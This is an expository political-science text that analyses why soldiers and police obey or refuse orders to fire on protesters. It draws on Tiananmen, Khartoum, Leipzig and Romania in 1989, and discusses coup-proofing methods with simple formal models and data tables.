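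Broadcasts can also restore obedience. On 23 February 1981 armed Civil Guards seized the Spanish parliament, and a general in Valencia put tanks on the streets. This was an attempted coup without mass protest, but other officers still had to guess which side their colleagues would take. Shortly after one in the morning King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and condemned the coup. The tanks in Valencia withdrew within hours. The king had also spent the evening telephoning regional commanders, so it is hard to say how much the broadcast contributed. Unlike the calls, though, the broadcast let each officer know what the king was telling the others.

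A rumour of refusal may have the same effect as a real one if enough people believe it. General Ammar later denied the story of his refusal in Tunisia, but it could still have encouraged protesters and soldiers to expect restraint. Nobody seems to have measured how many soldiers heard it before President Ben Ali fled, so its effect on them is unknown. Rumours can also keep soldiers obedient, such as reports that a loyal division is approaching or that mutineers in a neighbouring unit have been executed.

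A statement by a respected officer can both spread news and prompt soldiers to act if each has been waiting for someone else to move first. These soldiers may also expect the officer to protect them afterwards. How much the statement encourages them depends on whether he still commands troops.

Rulers try to influence whether their security forces expect the regime to survive. Frugé (2019), in *Repressive agent defections*, models a ruler who may use repression partly to distort how likely his removal appears, and so deter his enforcers from defecting. On this view, a crackdown is meant to influence soldiers as well as protesters. If it goes badly, it makes the ruler's removal look more likely to the soldiers.

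### Xu Qinxian and Tiananmen Square

In May 1989, after students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks, China's leaders decided to impose martial law. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. He was in hospital with a kidney stone on 18 May when his superiors called him to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. They ordered him to send 15,000 armed men with armoured vehicles to Beijing by 20 May, and he refused to lead them.

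Outsiders learned of this mostly from interviews. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, reported that Xu had told the historian Yang Jisheng he would rather lose his head than be a criminal in the eyes of history. In November 2025 someone leaked six hours of video from his secret court martial, which Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates to 17 March 1990. Three historians of the protests told The New York Times that they considered the video authentic or saw no reason to doubt it (*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, 2025).

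Xu explained his reasoning to the judges, according to an English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). He had told his superiors that the protests were a mass political movement and should be dealt with mainly by political means. If they needed force, the police should be enough, and if they had to use the army, it should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said the lines were clear in a battle, but here soldiers and civilians, good people and bad, were mixed together. He suggested that the country's leading bodies, perhaps including the legislature, discuss the order first. He denied a witness's claim that he had called it improper to issue such an order in the Communist Party's name.

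Xu's refusal was narrower than the legend suggests. He said he had thought that his army "should resolutely execute" the order but had been unwilling to take part himself. When his superiors pressed him, he telephoned the army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, and passed the order on. The next day an officer begged him to stay with the army if it went into Beijing. The New York Times reports that he agreed, but by then it was too late. War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, describes him as "removed for wavering". As a defendant facing prison, Xu had good reason to play down his defiance, but Wang, a witness for the prosecution, confirmed that Xu had relayed the order.

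In the worked example's terms, Xu behaved like someone whose moral cost outweighed any likely reward or penalty. He did not need to believe that other generals would refuse. He reminded his superiors that they could dismiss him, and they soon did.

Xu also gave other commanders little reason to expect a wider refusal. He told Wang that he disagreed with the order and would not command, but he left Wang and his colleagues to work out how to carry it out. The officers who heard him refuse in person were mainly his superiors and their staff. One of them, General Dai Jingsheng, told investigators that the room went silent for about a minute. The historian Wu Renhua thinks the leadership may have summoned generals one at a time so that they could not share their doubts. The leadership also gave the orders orally, and afterwards it cut Xu off from his officers.

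News of the refusal did get out. At the trial, the prosecutor read out foreign press reports that the commander of the 38th had refused orders or resigned, and leaflets from the square that called him a "Hero of Democracy". The prosecutor claimed that the publicity had encouraged the protesters and made the troops' task harder. But a soldier who believed the leaflets would have learned only that one general was no longer in command, and he could not see any unit of the 38th standing with the crowd.

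Seven retired generals, including a former defence minister, Zhang Aiping, also objected, signing a letter in May urging that the army not enter the city or fire on the people. They had great prestige but no troops, and the serving commanders later declared their support for martial law.

The crowds did more to delay the army. When troops first tried to enter Beijing around 20 May, residents blocked the roads and the columns pulled back. The leadership then had two weeks to bring in forces from other parts of the country. The plan Xu saw had called for 50,000 troops, so his army's 15,000 made up 30 per cent of the first wave. Losing all of them would have been serious, but the leadership lost only the commander. Under a new commander, the 38th shot protesters and bystanders on its way into the city on the night of 3 June.

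Some units still held back. Men of the 28th Group Army abandoned their vehicles to angry crowds in western Beijing on 4 June, but the army had already cleared the square, so their refusal came too late to affect what other units expected. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. He told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2011 that he had no regrets, and he died in 2021.

### The sit-in in Khartoum

In Sudan, the first members of the security forces to break with President Omar al-Bashir were mostly soldiers and junior officers, and they did so in front of thousands of people. Protests over bread prices had begun in December 2018 and grown into demands that he leave after almost thirty years in power. The organisers called a march on the army's headquarters in Khartoum for 6 April 2019, the anniversary of the army's removal of another ruler, Jaafar Nimeiri, after a popular uprising in 1985. The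 marchers and the officers both remembered this precedent, and each side knew that the other did.

The marchers reached the headquarters and stayed. Over the next few nights, allied militiamen joined Bashir's secret police, the National Intelligence and Security Service, in attacking the sit-in. Soldiers let protesters shelter inside the military compound and fired back at the attackers, and some of the soldiers died.

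Any officer at the headquarters could now see that part of the army would fight to protect the crowd. A commander who ordered the rest to clear the sit-in had to expect his soldiers to fight each other at the headquarters gates. Protesters could see this too, and more of them came. On 9 April the police command ordered its men not to intervene. Two days later the defence minister, Ahmed Awad Ibn Auf, announced on state television that the army had arrested Bashir.

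Reuters reported that Bashir went to bed the night before his overthrow believing the protests posed no threat to him. His intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, had assured him at the palace that his men would contain or crush the sit-in. When Bashir woke, regular soldiers had replaced his guards. The commanders had coordinated with one another while he still expected them to obey.

The order of events suggests that the soldiers at the gates influenced their generals, but the generals had other reasons to act. Bashir was short of money, and allies in the Gulf had stopped helping him. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, who led the powerful paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, also turned against him. The leadership in Beijing had replaced one reluctant general and could call on many other armies. Bashir could not do the same because the commanders of his other forces were also abandoning him.

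Xu far outranked the men who opened the gates in Khartoum, so rank alone can't explain why their action had more effect than his. Like the mutineers in Petrograd and Antananarivo, the men in Khartoum stayed together and armed in the capital, where other soldiers could see them.

Bashir's fall left the generals in power, so the protesters stayed outside the headquarters and demanded a civilian government. Before dawn on 3 June the Rapid Support Forces and other security men stormed the sit-in, and doctors aligned with the protesters counted more than a hundred dead. The army's commanders were now on the same side as the attackers, and this time the soldiers in the compound did not come out to defend the crowd.

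## How fear of refusal shaped the orders given in Eastern Europe in 1989

In parts of Eastern Europe in 1989, leaders probably held back from ordering attacks on the crowds partly because they doubted their forces would obey, though officials also had other reasons for restraint. If no order is given, nobody can refuse it, so the crisis leaves no record of disobedience even if fear of it decided the outcome. In Beijing and Khartoum, leaders did order attacks, so historians can study who obeyed.

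### Orders that nobody gives

Suppose that 100 rulers face mass protests, and that 40 of them have security forces that would refuse to shoot. Of those 40 rulers, 30 expect refusal and give no order, while the other 10 give the order and are refused. The 60 rulers with obedient forces all give the order and are obeyed. A researcher who counts refusals would find 10 in 70 orders, or 14 per cent, although 40 per cent of the forces would have refused. The better rulers are at predicting refusal, the fewer refusals the researcher finds, and the less rulers seem to depend on their security forces.

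Croissant and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including armies that stayed in their barracks. But a loyalty shift, read strictly, requires an army to decline an order or request, which excludes crises where leaders feared refusal so much that they never gave the order. Their list includes East Germany and Czechoslovakia, though there is no good evidence that anyone ordered either army to fire on the crowds in 1989.

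A ruler may hold back his forces even when he expects them to obey, because he fears sanctions, dislikes bloodshed, hopes that concessions will calm people or has too few men. Fear of refusal is a convincing explanation only if the decision-makers had heard of reluctance among their forces and changed their plans because of it. The evidence from Leipzig is good enough to check this fairly closely.

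### Leipzig before 9 October

Protests in Leipzig grew out of Monday peace prayers at St Nicholas Church. On 22 September 1989 Honecker told the ruling party's district secretaries to stifle hostile actions at the outset. Three days later about 5,000 people marched along the ring road after the prayers, and the police did not intervene, apparently because the march surprised them, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*. The next day Honecker signed Order 8/89, which told the security forces to prevent hostile actions "offensively".

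On 2 October as many as 20,000 people marched and broke through a police line. That evening riot police with truncheons, dogs and water cannon attacked a second march. *Redefreiheit* (2014), a collection of documents from bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, describes how the men reacted. Some belonged to the workers' militia, a part-time force of factory employees that the party controlled. The next day the Stasi, the secret police, noted that the militiamen thought they had faced a disciplined march, not the hooligans they had been told to expect. A conscript in the riot police recalled clearing a square with tears in his eyes while a woman carrying shopping and toys stood weeping in front of him. The commander of a riot police unit in the city wrote that his men had been ready for duty but strongly disliked such operations.

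Reports of reluctance were therefore going up the chain of command a week before the decisive march, but the police still used force again. On Saturday 7 October, they attacked a smaller crowd and arrested 210 people, compared with 20 on Monday 2 October. bpb suggests that the fear officers had felt that Monday had turned into aggression.

The regime also deployed 24 army companies in Dresden on the night of 4 October, after violent protests around the main station. They were mainly trainee officers and NCOs, perhaps because commanders trusted them more than ordinary conscripts. They had orders not to fire, though some did not exchange their guns for truncheons until the next morning. The East German army therefore did not stay entirely in its barracks, which is another reason to doubt that its conduct fits the definition of a loyalty shift.

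### Monday 9 October

Leipzig's district command, which put the area's armed forces under Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party leader, met at 7.30 in the morning. It approved a plan by the police chief, Major General Gerhard Straßenburg. Riot police with truncheons would attack the head of the march near the main station, and armoured vehicles would help push people into the side streets. Fire engines would spray dyed water so that the police could recognise anyone who escaped. The planners had set aside space for 760 prisoners.

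Two of the men present had doubts. The army's representative, Major General Günther Diederich, said his companies were poorly prepared to use force against the population and hardly knew how to handle a truncheon. The local Stasi chief, Manfred Hummitzsch, thought firearms and police equipment could no longer push back the demonstrations. By his own account, he had also forbidden his men on the streets to carry guns, although his minister, Erich Mielke, had ordered Stasi staff to keep their weapons with them. These details come from later interviews, because the command's minutes for those weeks are missing, and men who had served a fallen dictatorship had good reason to recall having doubts.

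The police expected up to 50,000 marchers and assembled about 8,000 men, according to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. The men included police, militia, Stasi units and companies of soldiers. Another 5,000 party members and state employees were to argue with the demonstrators and take up space in and around St Nicholas Church. Many workers in the city centre went home early, and parents had to collect their children from nursery school by 3 p.m. Rumours spread that hospitals were stocking blood, though historians have not settled whether this was true.

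The militia was already short of men. One battalion arrived at full strength, but five companies were only at 40 to 58 per cent. Hertle writes that half the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides. The opposition paper telegraph (1989) also mentioned riot police in Berlin and Leipzig who had refused to beat demonstrators, but it could not find out what had happened to them.

At 5 p.m. thousands of people attended prayers in four churches, where they heard an appeal for calm from six well-known local men. The conductor Kurt Masur, the cabaret artist Bernd-Lutz Lange and the theologian Peter Zimmermann had written it with three secretaries of the district party, who signed without Berlin's approval. Local radio broadcast the appeal that evening. One of the six later said they had also wanted to reach the police, militia, army and Stasi, according to *Leipzig im Herbst* (1990), Arsenal's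 notes for a documentary film. The three party secretaries' signatures may have mattered most to that audience, because a policeman who held back could now think that part of the local leadership agreed with him.

Between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. more than 70,000 people began to move along the ring road. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched live pictures without sound. At 6.35 Straßenburg got permission from the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, for his men to protect themselves instead of attacking. Hackenberg then ordered them to take no action unless the crowd attacked people or buildings. He also telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the station. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

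Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives a simpler account, in which nobody could reach Honecker, and Hackenberg revoked the order on his own. If Hertle is right, the party leadership gave no instructions at the decisive moment, but a minister in Berlin approved the retreat. Krenz later claimed credit for the decision, but the timing of his call does not support his claim.

### Why the police stood back

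Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd made the commanders unwilling to stop the march. The marchers outnumbered the forces by almost nine to one, but the plan had assumed about six to one. The interior ministry's chief of staff, Karl-Heinz Wagner, said there was no way to push so many people off the ring road. Schneider (1990), in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, also credits the crowd and thinks the appeal by the six helped but was not decisive.

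Wagner was right about the shortage of men only if shooting was out of the question. The police had armoured vehicles whose drivers carried submachine guns, and gunfire had cleared far larger crowds in Beijing four months earlier. Schneider wrote that nobody knew whether a special order to shoot existed. The commanders in Leipzig may have ruled out gunfire because they objected to it, because Berlin had not clearly ordered it or because they expected their men to refuse. The surviving evidence does not show which reason mattered most.

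The commanders had heard doubts about the men that morning and still approved the attack, so those doubts cannot be the whole explanation. The number of marchers and the number of militiamen who turned up did change during the day. Most likely, the crowd made the plan look hopeless, and reluctance in the ranks left fewer men to carry it out and less reason to try something bloodier.

A struggle within the leadership may also have helped. On 8 October Krenz, Mielke and Dickel met in Mielke's office without Honecker's knowledge and discussed changes in the leadership. Krenz hoped to succeed Honecker and had reason to avoid beginning his rule with a massacre. But Dickel sent orders that evening to prevent demonstrations, and Krenz had praised the Chinese crackdown, according to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*.

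The effect of 9 October on later orders is clearer. The next day the political department of the Leipzig police reported that many officers believed police methods could no longer deal with the protests. On 13 October, five days before his colleagues removed him, Honecker signed a new order that banned the use of firearms against demonstrators as a matter of principle.

### How the crowds grew

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She argues that each march publicly revealed how bad people privately thought the regime was. People who had stayed at home but shared this view could then see how many agreed with them. On this theory, a march has most effect when it is larger than people expected and when moderates take part, because everyone already knows that extremists will protest.

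| Date in 1989 | Estimated crowd | What the security forces did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | Did not intervene |
| 2 October | 8,000 to 20,000 | Blocked the march, then attacked |
| 9 October | More than 70,000 | Prepared to attack, then stood back |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Stood aside |
| 23 October | 250,000 | Stood aside |
| 30 October | 300,000 | Stood aside |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | Stood aside |

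These are rough estimates. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 50,000 for 9 October, while *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* (Bierbach, 2019) gives 70,000 to 100,000. By any of these figures, the crowd at least doubled between 2 and 9 October, when people still had good reason to fear violence. The police retreat cannot explain that increase, though it probably helps explain the later ones.

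Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gives a small example of how turnout can change so much without any change in people's opinions. Ten people want a new regime, and at least three must protest to get it. The new regime is worth 1 to each of them. Each has a private cost of protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and joins only if that cost is below a cutoff C. In equilibrium C equals the chance that one person's participation is decisive, which is the chance that exactly two of the other nine join:

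36 C² (1 − C)⁷ = C.

The three solutions are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. If everyone expects few others to protest, each person has a 3.6 per cent chance of joining, and the revolt has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If the same ten people, with the same costs, expect more others to protest, each has a 28 per cent chance of joining, and the revolt succeeds more than half the time.

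The example leaves out the police, who were watching the same marches. A militiaman who had expected hooligans and saw families also learned that ordinary people had joined the protests, and he could guess that the men beside him had noticed it.

### Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria

Disobedience took different forms in four countries of the Soviet bloc, and it came at different stages.

| Country | Who resisted | When |
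|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | Commanders and subordinates | Before concessions |
| Romania | Subordinates | Before concessions |
| East Germany | Commanders and subordinates | After concessions |
| Bulgaria | Commanders and subordinates | After concessions |

The entry for East Germany is open to question, because the militiamen who stayed at home on 9 October did so before Honecker had made any important concession to the marchers. The classification is easier to defend if only open resistance counts as defection, but that definition leaves out fear of refusal.

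In Czechoslovakia, riot police beat students in Prague on 17 November, and within days hundreds of thousands of people were protesting. The party called militia units into the capital, but crowds jeered at them, many of the men did not want to fight, and the leadership sent them home. The army prepared for action, and its commanders told the leadership they were ready. The defence minister, Milán Václavík, then said on television that the army would not act against the people. The party leader, Miloš Jakeš, and the rest of the Politburo resigned on 24 November without ordering the army in.

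The militia's failure fits the idea that leaders gave up because they doubted their forces. The army's conduct is harder to interpret, because Jakeš's failure to give the order is equally consistent with two explanations. If Václavík's private offer was sincere, Jakeš turned down help he could have had, and something other than fear of refusal must have restrained him. If Jakeš thought the conscripts would disobey no matter what their minister promised, he held back because he feared refusal.

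Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, fell before the protests became large, which helps to explain why Bulgaria is not among the forty endgames. His Politburo colleagues forced him out on 10 November with the support of the defence minister, Dobri Dzhurov. On 14 December a hostile crowd surrounded parliament in Sofia, and a camera recorded the new leader, Petar Mladenov, remarking that it would be best if the tanks came, though none did. When the recording became public the next summer, the outcry forced him to resign as president. Without it, it would look as if nobody in power had considered using the army that day. The recording does not show whether Mladenov dropped the idea because he doubted the army, because others talked him out of it or because he had never meant it seriously.

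### Romania

Ceaușescu gave the order to shoot that other Eastern European leaders avoided. On 17 December, the day of his conference call about Timișoara, he learned that some troops had gone onto the streets without live ammunition. He accused his defence minister, General Vasile Milea, and two security chiefs of failing him and threatened to dismiss them. The army then received ammunition and used it that night, but three days later it withdrew when faced with huge crowds of workers.

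On 21 December a crowd in Bucharest interrupted Ceaușescu's speech from the balcony of the party headquarters. Soldiers and police killed dozens of people in the city that night. The next morning the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. State radio announced that he was a traitor who had killed himself. An official inquiry in 2005 supported suicide, but many soldiers concluded at the time that Ceaușescu had had him killed for refusing to shoot, and that belief mattered more that day than how he had actually died.

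Ceaușescu turned to General Victor Stănculescu, who had just helped direct the repression in Timișoara. Stănculescu had asked a doctor to put his healthy leg in plaster, apparently to avoid further duty. He ordered the troops around the headquarters back to barracks, and soldiers began to embrace demonstrators. Around noon Ceaușescu fled by helicopter as the crowd broke into the building. The army joined the new government, and confused shooting continued for days. Most of the revolution's roughly 1,100 deaths came after Ceaușescu fled.

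Researchers can code Romania differently depending on the date, place and rank they choose. The army repressed protesters on 17 December, refused to do so in Timișoara on the 20th, repressed them in Bucharest on the 21st and changed sides on the 22nd. In some places soldiers stopped obeying before their generals did, while in Bucharest a general's order made it safe for them to stop. Stănculescu counts as both an enforcer and a defector within one week, and a court later convicted him of the killings in Timișoara.

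If Croissant and colleagues had coded the army's first response, Romania would count as a case of repression. The proportion of cases in which rulers left within a year would then be 12 of 14 for loyalty shifts (86 per cent) and 13 of 20 for repression (65 per cent). Those shares are close to the originals, so this one doubtful case does not change their overall result.

### How much Soviet backing mattered

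Many historians explain the events of 1989 mainly by Moscow's decision not to use force. In June 1953 half a million East Germans revolted, and Lange and Lange note in *David gegen Goliath* that only Soviet tanks could stop them. Soviet forces also crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, told the United Nations in December 1988 that every country should be free to choose its own system. More than 300,000 Soviet troops were still in East Germany in October 1989, but they stayed in their barracks.

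Gorbachev's policy explains the timing better than events within any one country. Reluctant militiamen and unpopular rulers had existed for decades, but communist leaders in four countries fell between October and December 1989. The policy also encouraged the crowds. Marchers in Leipzig chanted "Gorby, Gorby!" on 2 October, and Lohmann cites research that Gorbachev's reforms made protesting less risky.

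Soviet backing had also made domestic refusal less important. In 1953 East German leaders could lose control of their own police and still stay in power, because Soviet soldiers, who had no relatives in the crowd, would suppress the protests. Once Soviet troops would no longer intervene, leaders had to rely entirely on their own police, militia and conscripts, whose doubts could now decide the outcome. The loss of Soviet backing and the fear of refusal are therefore partly dependent explanations.

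| Fact | Fear of refusal | Size of the crowd | Loss of Soviet backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leaders fell within about ten weeks | Does not explain it alone | Explains part of it | Explains it well |
| Leipzig's police attacked on 7 October and stood back on 9 October | Explains part of it | Explains it well | Does not explain it |
| Prague's leaders sent the militia home | Explains it well | Explains part of it | Explains part of it |
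| Ceaușescu ordered troops to shoot | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |
| Romania's army changed sides | Does not apply, since soldiers actually refused | Explains part of it | Explains little |

Soviet policy was the same on 7 October as on 9 October, so it cannot account for the difference in police behaviour. It also explains little about Romania, which Soviet troops had left in 1958 and whose ruler relied on his own forces.

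Communist governments could sometimes put down a mass movement without Soviet soldiers. In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on Poland with Polish troops and police, who obeyed and killed striking miners. He acted under heavy Soviet pressure and could expect Moscow to approve. East Germany's leaders had lost that support by 1989, but they still had a large police force, an army and the Stasi. Gorbachev's decision alone therefore cannot explain why they did not use these forces as Jaruzelski had used his.

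## How rulers secure obedience, and what it costs them

Few rulers can call on a foreign army, as East Germany's leaders did in 1953, so most try to make their own forces reliable before a crisis begins. Many of their methods are forms of coup-proofing, which makes it hard for the armed forces to act together against the ruler. Each of the seven methods in the table targets a different reason security forces might refuse to shoot.

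| Method | Cause of refusal it is meant to remove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and privilege | Having little to lose if the ruler falls | Worth little once soldiers expect him to fall |
| Counterbalancing | The expectation that other units will also refuse | Breeds rivalry between forces |
| Loyalist stacking | Sympathy with the crowd, and hope of a career under the next government | Alienates those it excludes |
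| Foreign or out-of-region troops | Ties of family, region or faith | Depends on money or a foreign ally |
| Surveillance of the forces | The chance to refuse unnoticed or plan with others | The watchers must be loyal too |
| Punishment | The belief that refusing is cheap | Works only while the ruler seems likely to survive |
| Shared guilt | Hope of safety after the ruler falls | An immunity deal or a coup may offer a way out |

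The enforcer in the earlier worked example can show how some of these methods compare. He earns 1 if he obeys and repression succeeds, pays a penalty of 4 if he refuses and it succeeds, and loses 5 if he obeys and it fails. Suppose that he has also killed for the ruler before, so that the next government will punish him by an amount G even if he refuses now. He then obeys when

p ≥ (L + m − G) / (b + L + P − G).

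The table gives the chance of success he needs before he will obey.

| Situation | No moral objection | Moral cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The ruler triples the reward | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| The ruler catches only half of those who refuse | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| The enforcer already faces a punishment of 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

A ruler who replaces local soldiers with outsiders moves from the right-hand column to the left. The sizes of the effects depend on invented numbers, but with any numbers, guilt differs from pay and punishment because it matters if the ruler falls. It can therefore keep men fighting for a ruler who will probably lose.

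Counterbalancing and surveillance also affect what enforcers expect of each other. An officer who thinks of refusing must consider whether a rival force will arrest him and whether the colleague he confides in is an informer. Communist armies placed political officers in their units for this kind of surveillance. In 1989, Xu Qinxian passed his order to one of these political officers.

Rulers can stack the military with loyalists even where there is no ethnic divide. Croissant and colleagues note that South Korea is one of the world's most homogeneous societies, yet its military rulers favoured Hanahoe, a faction of academy graduates who nearly all came from the rulers' home province.

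### Counterbalancing and stacking in the forty endgames

Counterbalancing was common among rulers who reached an endgame, but their armies did not defend them especially often. Of the 40 rulers, 28 had at least one agency that spied on the army or acted as a counterweight to it, and 17 had stacked the army with loyalists. The rows for rulers who did not use each method were calculated by subtracting from the totals.

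| Ruler's method | Endgames | Army repressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| No counterbalancing | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Loyalist stacking | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| No loyalist stacking | 23 | 8 | 35% |

By a Fisher exact test, a gap as large as the one for counterbalancing would arise by chance about half the time. A gap as large as the one for stacking would arise about one time in nine, which is suggestive but weak evidence. The stacked armies of the Philippines in 1986, South Korea in 1987 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005 still abandoned their rulers.

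Five of the six coups struck rulers who had counterbalanced their armies with rival forces. Croissant and colleagues think this practice may create grievances that make officers more likely to plot. But most rulers in the dataset counterbalanced, so about four of the six coups would have struck such rulers even if coups and counterbalancing were unrelated. Rulers who fear a coup also have the most reason to set up a rival force.

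These figures probably understate how much counterbalancing helps rulers, because the list leaves out those who survive without needing the army, as Lukashenko did in 2020.

### Splitting forces to specialize or to control

A country may have several armed forces because its ruler fears a coup or because different jobs need different training. Dworschak calls the second arrangement "differentiation" and argues that it makes defection less likely, because troops with the right equipment for crowds or guerrillas expect to win and so have less reason to join the other side. India's government, for example, has little fear of a coup but keeps heavy forces for a war with Pakistan and lighter ones for insurgencies at home.

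Dworschak tested this on 144 campaigns, violent and nonviolent, in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. His index rises with the number of ground forces and is higher when their sizes are unequal, because a small unit beside a large army is more likely to do specialist work than to counterbalance the army. A country with one force scores 3, one with two equal forces scores about 3.3, and one with a 90 to 10 split scores about 3.6. He could not observe why governments had split their forces, so he used each country's underlying coup risk as a stand-in.

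Where coup risk was very low, raising the index from 3 to 5 cut the predicted chance of defection from 76 to 14 per cent. Where coup risk was high, a higher index probably went with more defection. The 76 per cent figure applies to unusual cases, since defection occurred in only about a fifth of the campaign-years with a record. At the median coup risk, his coefficients imply that one more point on the index roughly halves the odds of defection. He counted only enforcers who openly joined the opposition, so an army that stayed in barracks would not count as defecting.

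Dworschak uses Tunisia as an example. President Habib Bourguiba funded the army well and called it in only when the interior ministry's forces could not cope. The army disliked putting down the uprisings of 1978 and 1984 but did so. Dworschak argues that units defected in 2011 because Bourguiba's successor, Ben Ali, had not trained or equipped them for large protests, though it is doubtful that Ben Ali ever ordered them to shoot.

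### Forces tied to one man

A ruler's personal control over the security forces seems to matter more than their size. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, measured this control by five signs: whether the ruler had created a paramilitary force loyal to himself, controlled the security apparatus directly, chose senior officers as he liked, purged officers for disloyalty and promoted them for loyalty. In 181 protest campaigns between 1946 and 2010, state repression rose more under rulers with stronger personal control. The effect was largest in a campaign's first year and disappeared by about the fifth.

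This result is compatible with the poor record of counterbalancing in the endgames, because Chin and colleagues measured repression by all of a state's forces together. If a presidential guard shoots protesters while the army stays in barracks, their data still count it as repression. The five signs also combine counterbalancing with stacking and purges, so the study does not show which of them a ruler should choose.

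Personalized forces also seem to deter protest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ruler's personal control over the forces lowered the yearly chance of a major nonviolent campaign by about 1.4 percentage points, when such campaigns began in 3.8 per cent of years. People who expect the forces to shoot have reason to stay at home, and they expect others to do the same. But more repression does not always save the ruler. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings contrast with those of Grundholm (2020), who argues that personalist dictators are more likely to lose office during protests.

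Saddam Hussein's Iraq fits this account well. After uprisings by Shia and Kurds in 1991, he created the Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home town, Tikrit. These men could expect little from any government that replaced him. They defended him through the 1990s, and only the American invasion of 2003 removed him.

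### The danger of a strong force

In July 1958 Iraq's royal government ordered troops towards Jordan to support its ally King Hussein. They marched on Baghdad instead, overthrew the monarchy and killed King Faisal II. Economists would call this moral hazard, because someone given the means to do a job can use them for his own ends, and his employer cannot fully prevent it.

Milan Svolik argued in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that a ruler who excludes most people from power needs force to keep them out, but soldiers strong enough to defeat the public can also defeat him. The soldiers' leverage depends on the size of the threat from the public. If the police can handle it, the ruler can keep the army weak and obedient. If he needs the army for a moderate threat, officers can risk a confrontation to demand money and autonomy, and some confrontations end in a coup. If the threat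 is very large, the ruler depends on the army so heavily that he gives officers what they want without a confrontation. Svolik therefore expected open military intervention to be most common at moderate levels of threat, and found such a pattern using income inequality as a rough measure of the threat from the public.

Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni asked what an elite would do if it saw this danger coming. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), a rich minority wants to prevent a democracy that would tax it. It can do without a strong army and accept democracy. It can build one and pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or build one, pay less and accept the risk of a coup. In a stripped-down version of their model, soldiers stay loyal if

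w ≥ γy,

where w is their pay, γ is the chance that a coup would succeed and y is what they would take if they ruled. Let y be 10. An army with a 30 per cent chance of seizing power must receive at least 3. If new weapons raise the chance to 60 per cent, it must receive 6, even though its soldiers do the same work. Every gain in strength therefore raises the price of loyalty. The model also helps explain why soldiers overthrow new democracies. They expect an elected government to shrink the army once it can, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise.

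Secret policemen can exploit their position more quietly. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski distinguish two kinds of moral hazard. In "politics", security chiefs use their influence to take part of the ruler's own gains from power. In "corruption", they enrich themselves without directly reducing those gains, for instance by extorting businesses. In the model, the ruler and his agents both do better, and he is more likely to survive, when the agents can engage only in politics, even though politics directly reduces his share. A plausible reason is that agents with a share of the ruler's gains work harder to protect them, while agents with a profitable racket put some of their effort into that instead.

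In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), Jack Paine disputes the suggestion in these theories that a ruler must choose between a strong army and a loyal one. Officers can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by declining to defend him against a popular movement. A professional army may be able to defeat such a movement but see no reason to fight, since it can expect to survive under the next government. Suppose that such an army would defeat an uprising 90 per cent of the time if it fought, but fights only half the time. It would save the ruler 45 per cent of the time. A less capable but loyal army that fights 95 per cent of the time, and wins 70 per cent of those fights, would save him about 67 per cent of the time.

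The loyalists' lack of skill may hardly matter against unarmed people. Chin and colleagues quote a former mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in 2011. He said it was "very easy" to scatter a crowd in Tripoli, because his unit would kill three or four people at the front and the rest would run.

Paine's argument is persuasive for protests but less so for wars, where skill matters more. A force that is loyal to its patron today can also still turn on him later. Omar al-Bashir built up Sudan's Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from his own army. Their commander helped remove him in 2019, and four years later the Rapid Support Forces and the army went to war. Russia's Wagner group, a private army that the Kremlin had financed, sent a column towards Moscow in June 2023 after its leader quarrelled with the defence ministry.

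### Bahrain, Syria, Libya and Yemen

The rulers of Bahrain, Syria, Libya and Yemen had all tied parts of their security forces to themselves before 2011. The most favoured units stayed loyal in all four countries, but the share of the other forces that stayed loyal varied.

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, and most Bahraini citizens are Shia. The family had filled the army with Sunnis, many of them from other countries. On 17 February 2011 security forces cleared the main protest camp, at Pearl Roundabout in the capital, and killed several people. After the protesters returned, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates crossed into Bahrain on 14 March, and Bahraini forces cleared the site again two days later. No unit broke away, and the king kept his throne.

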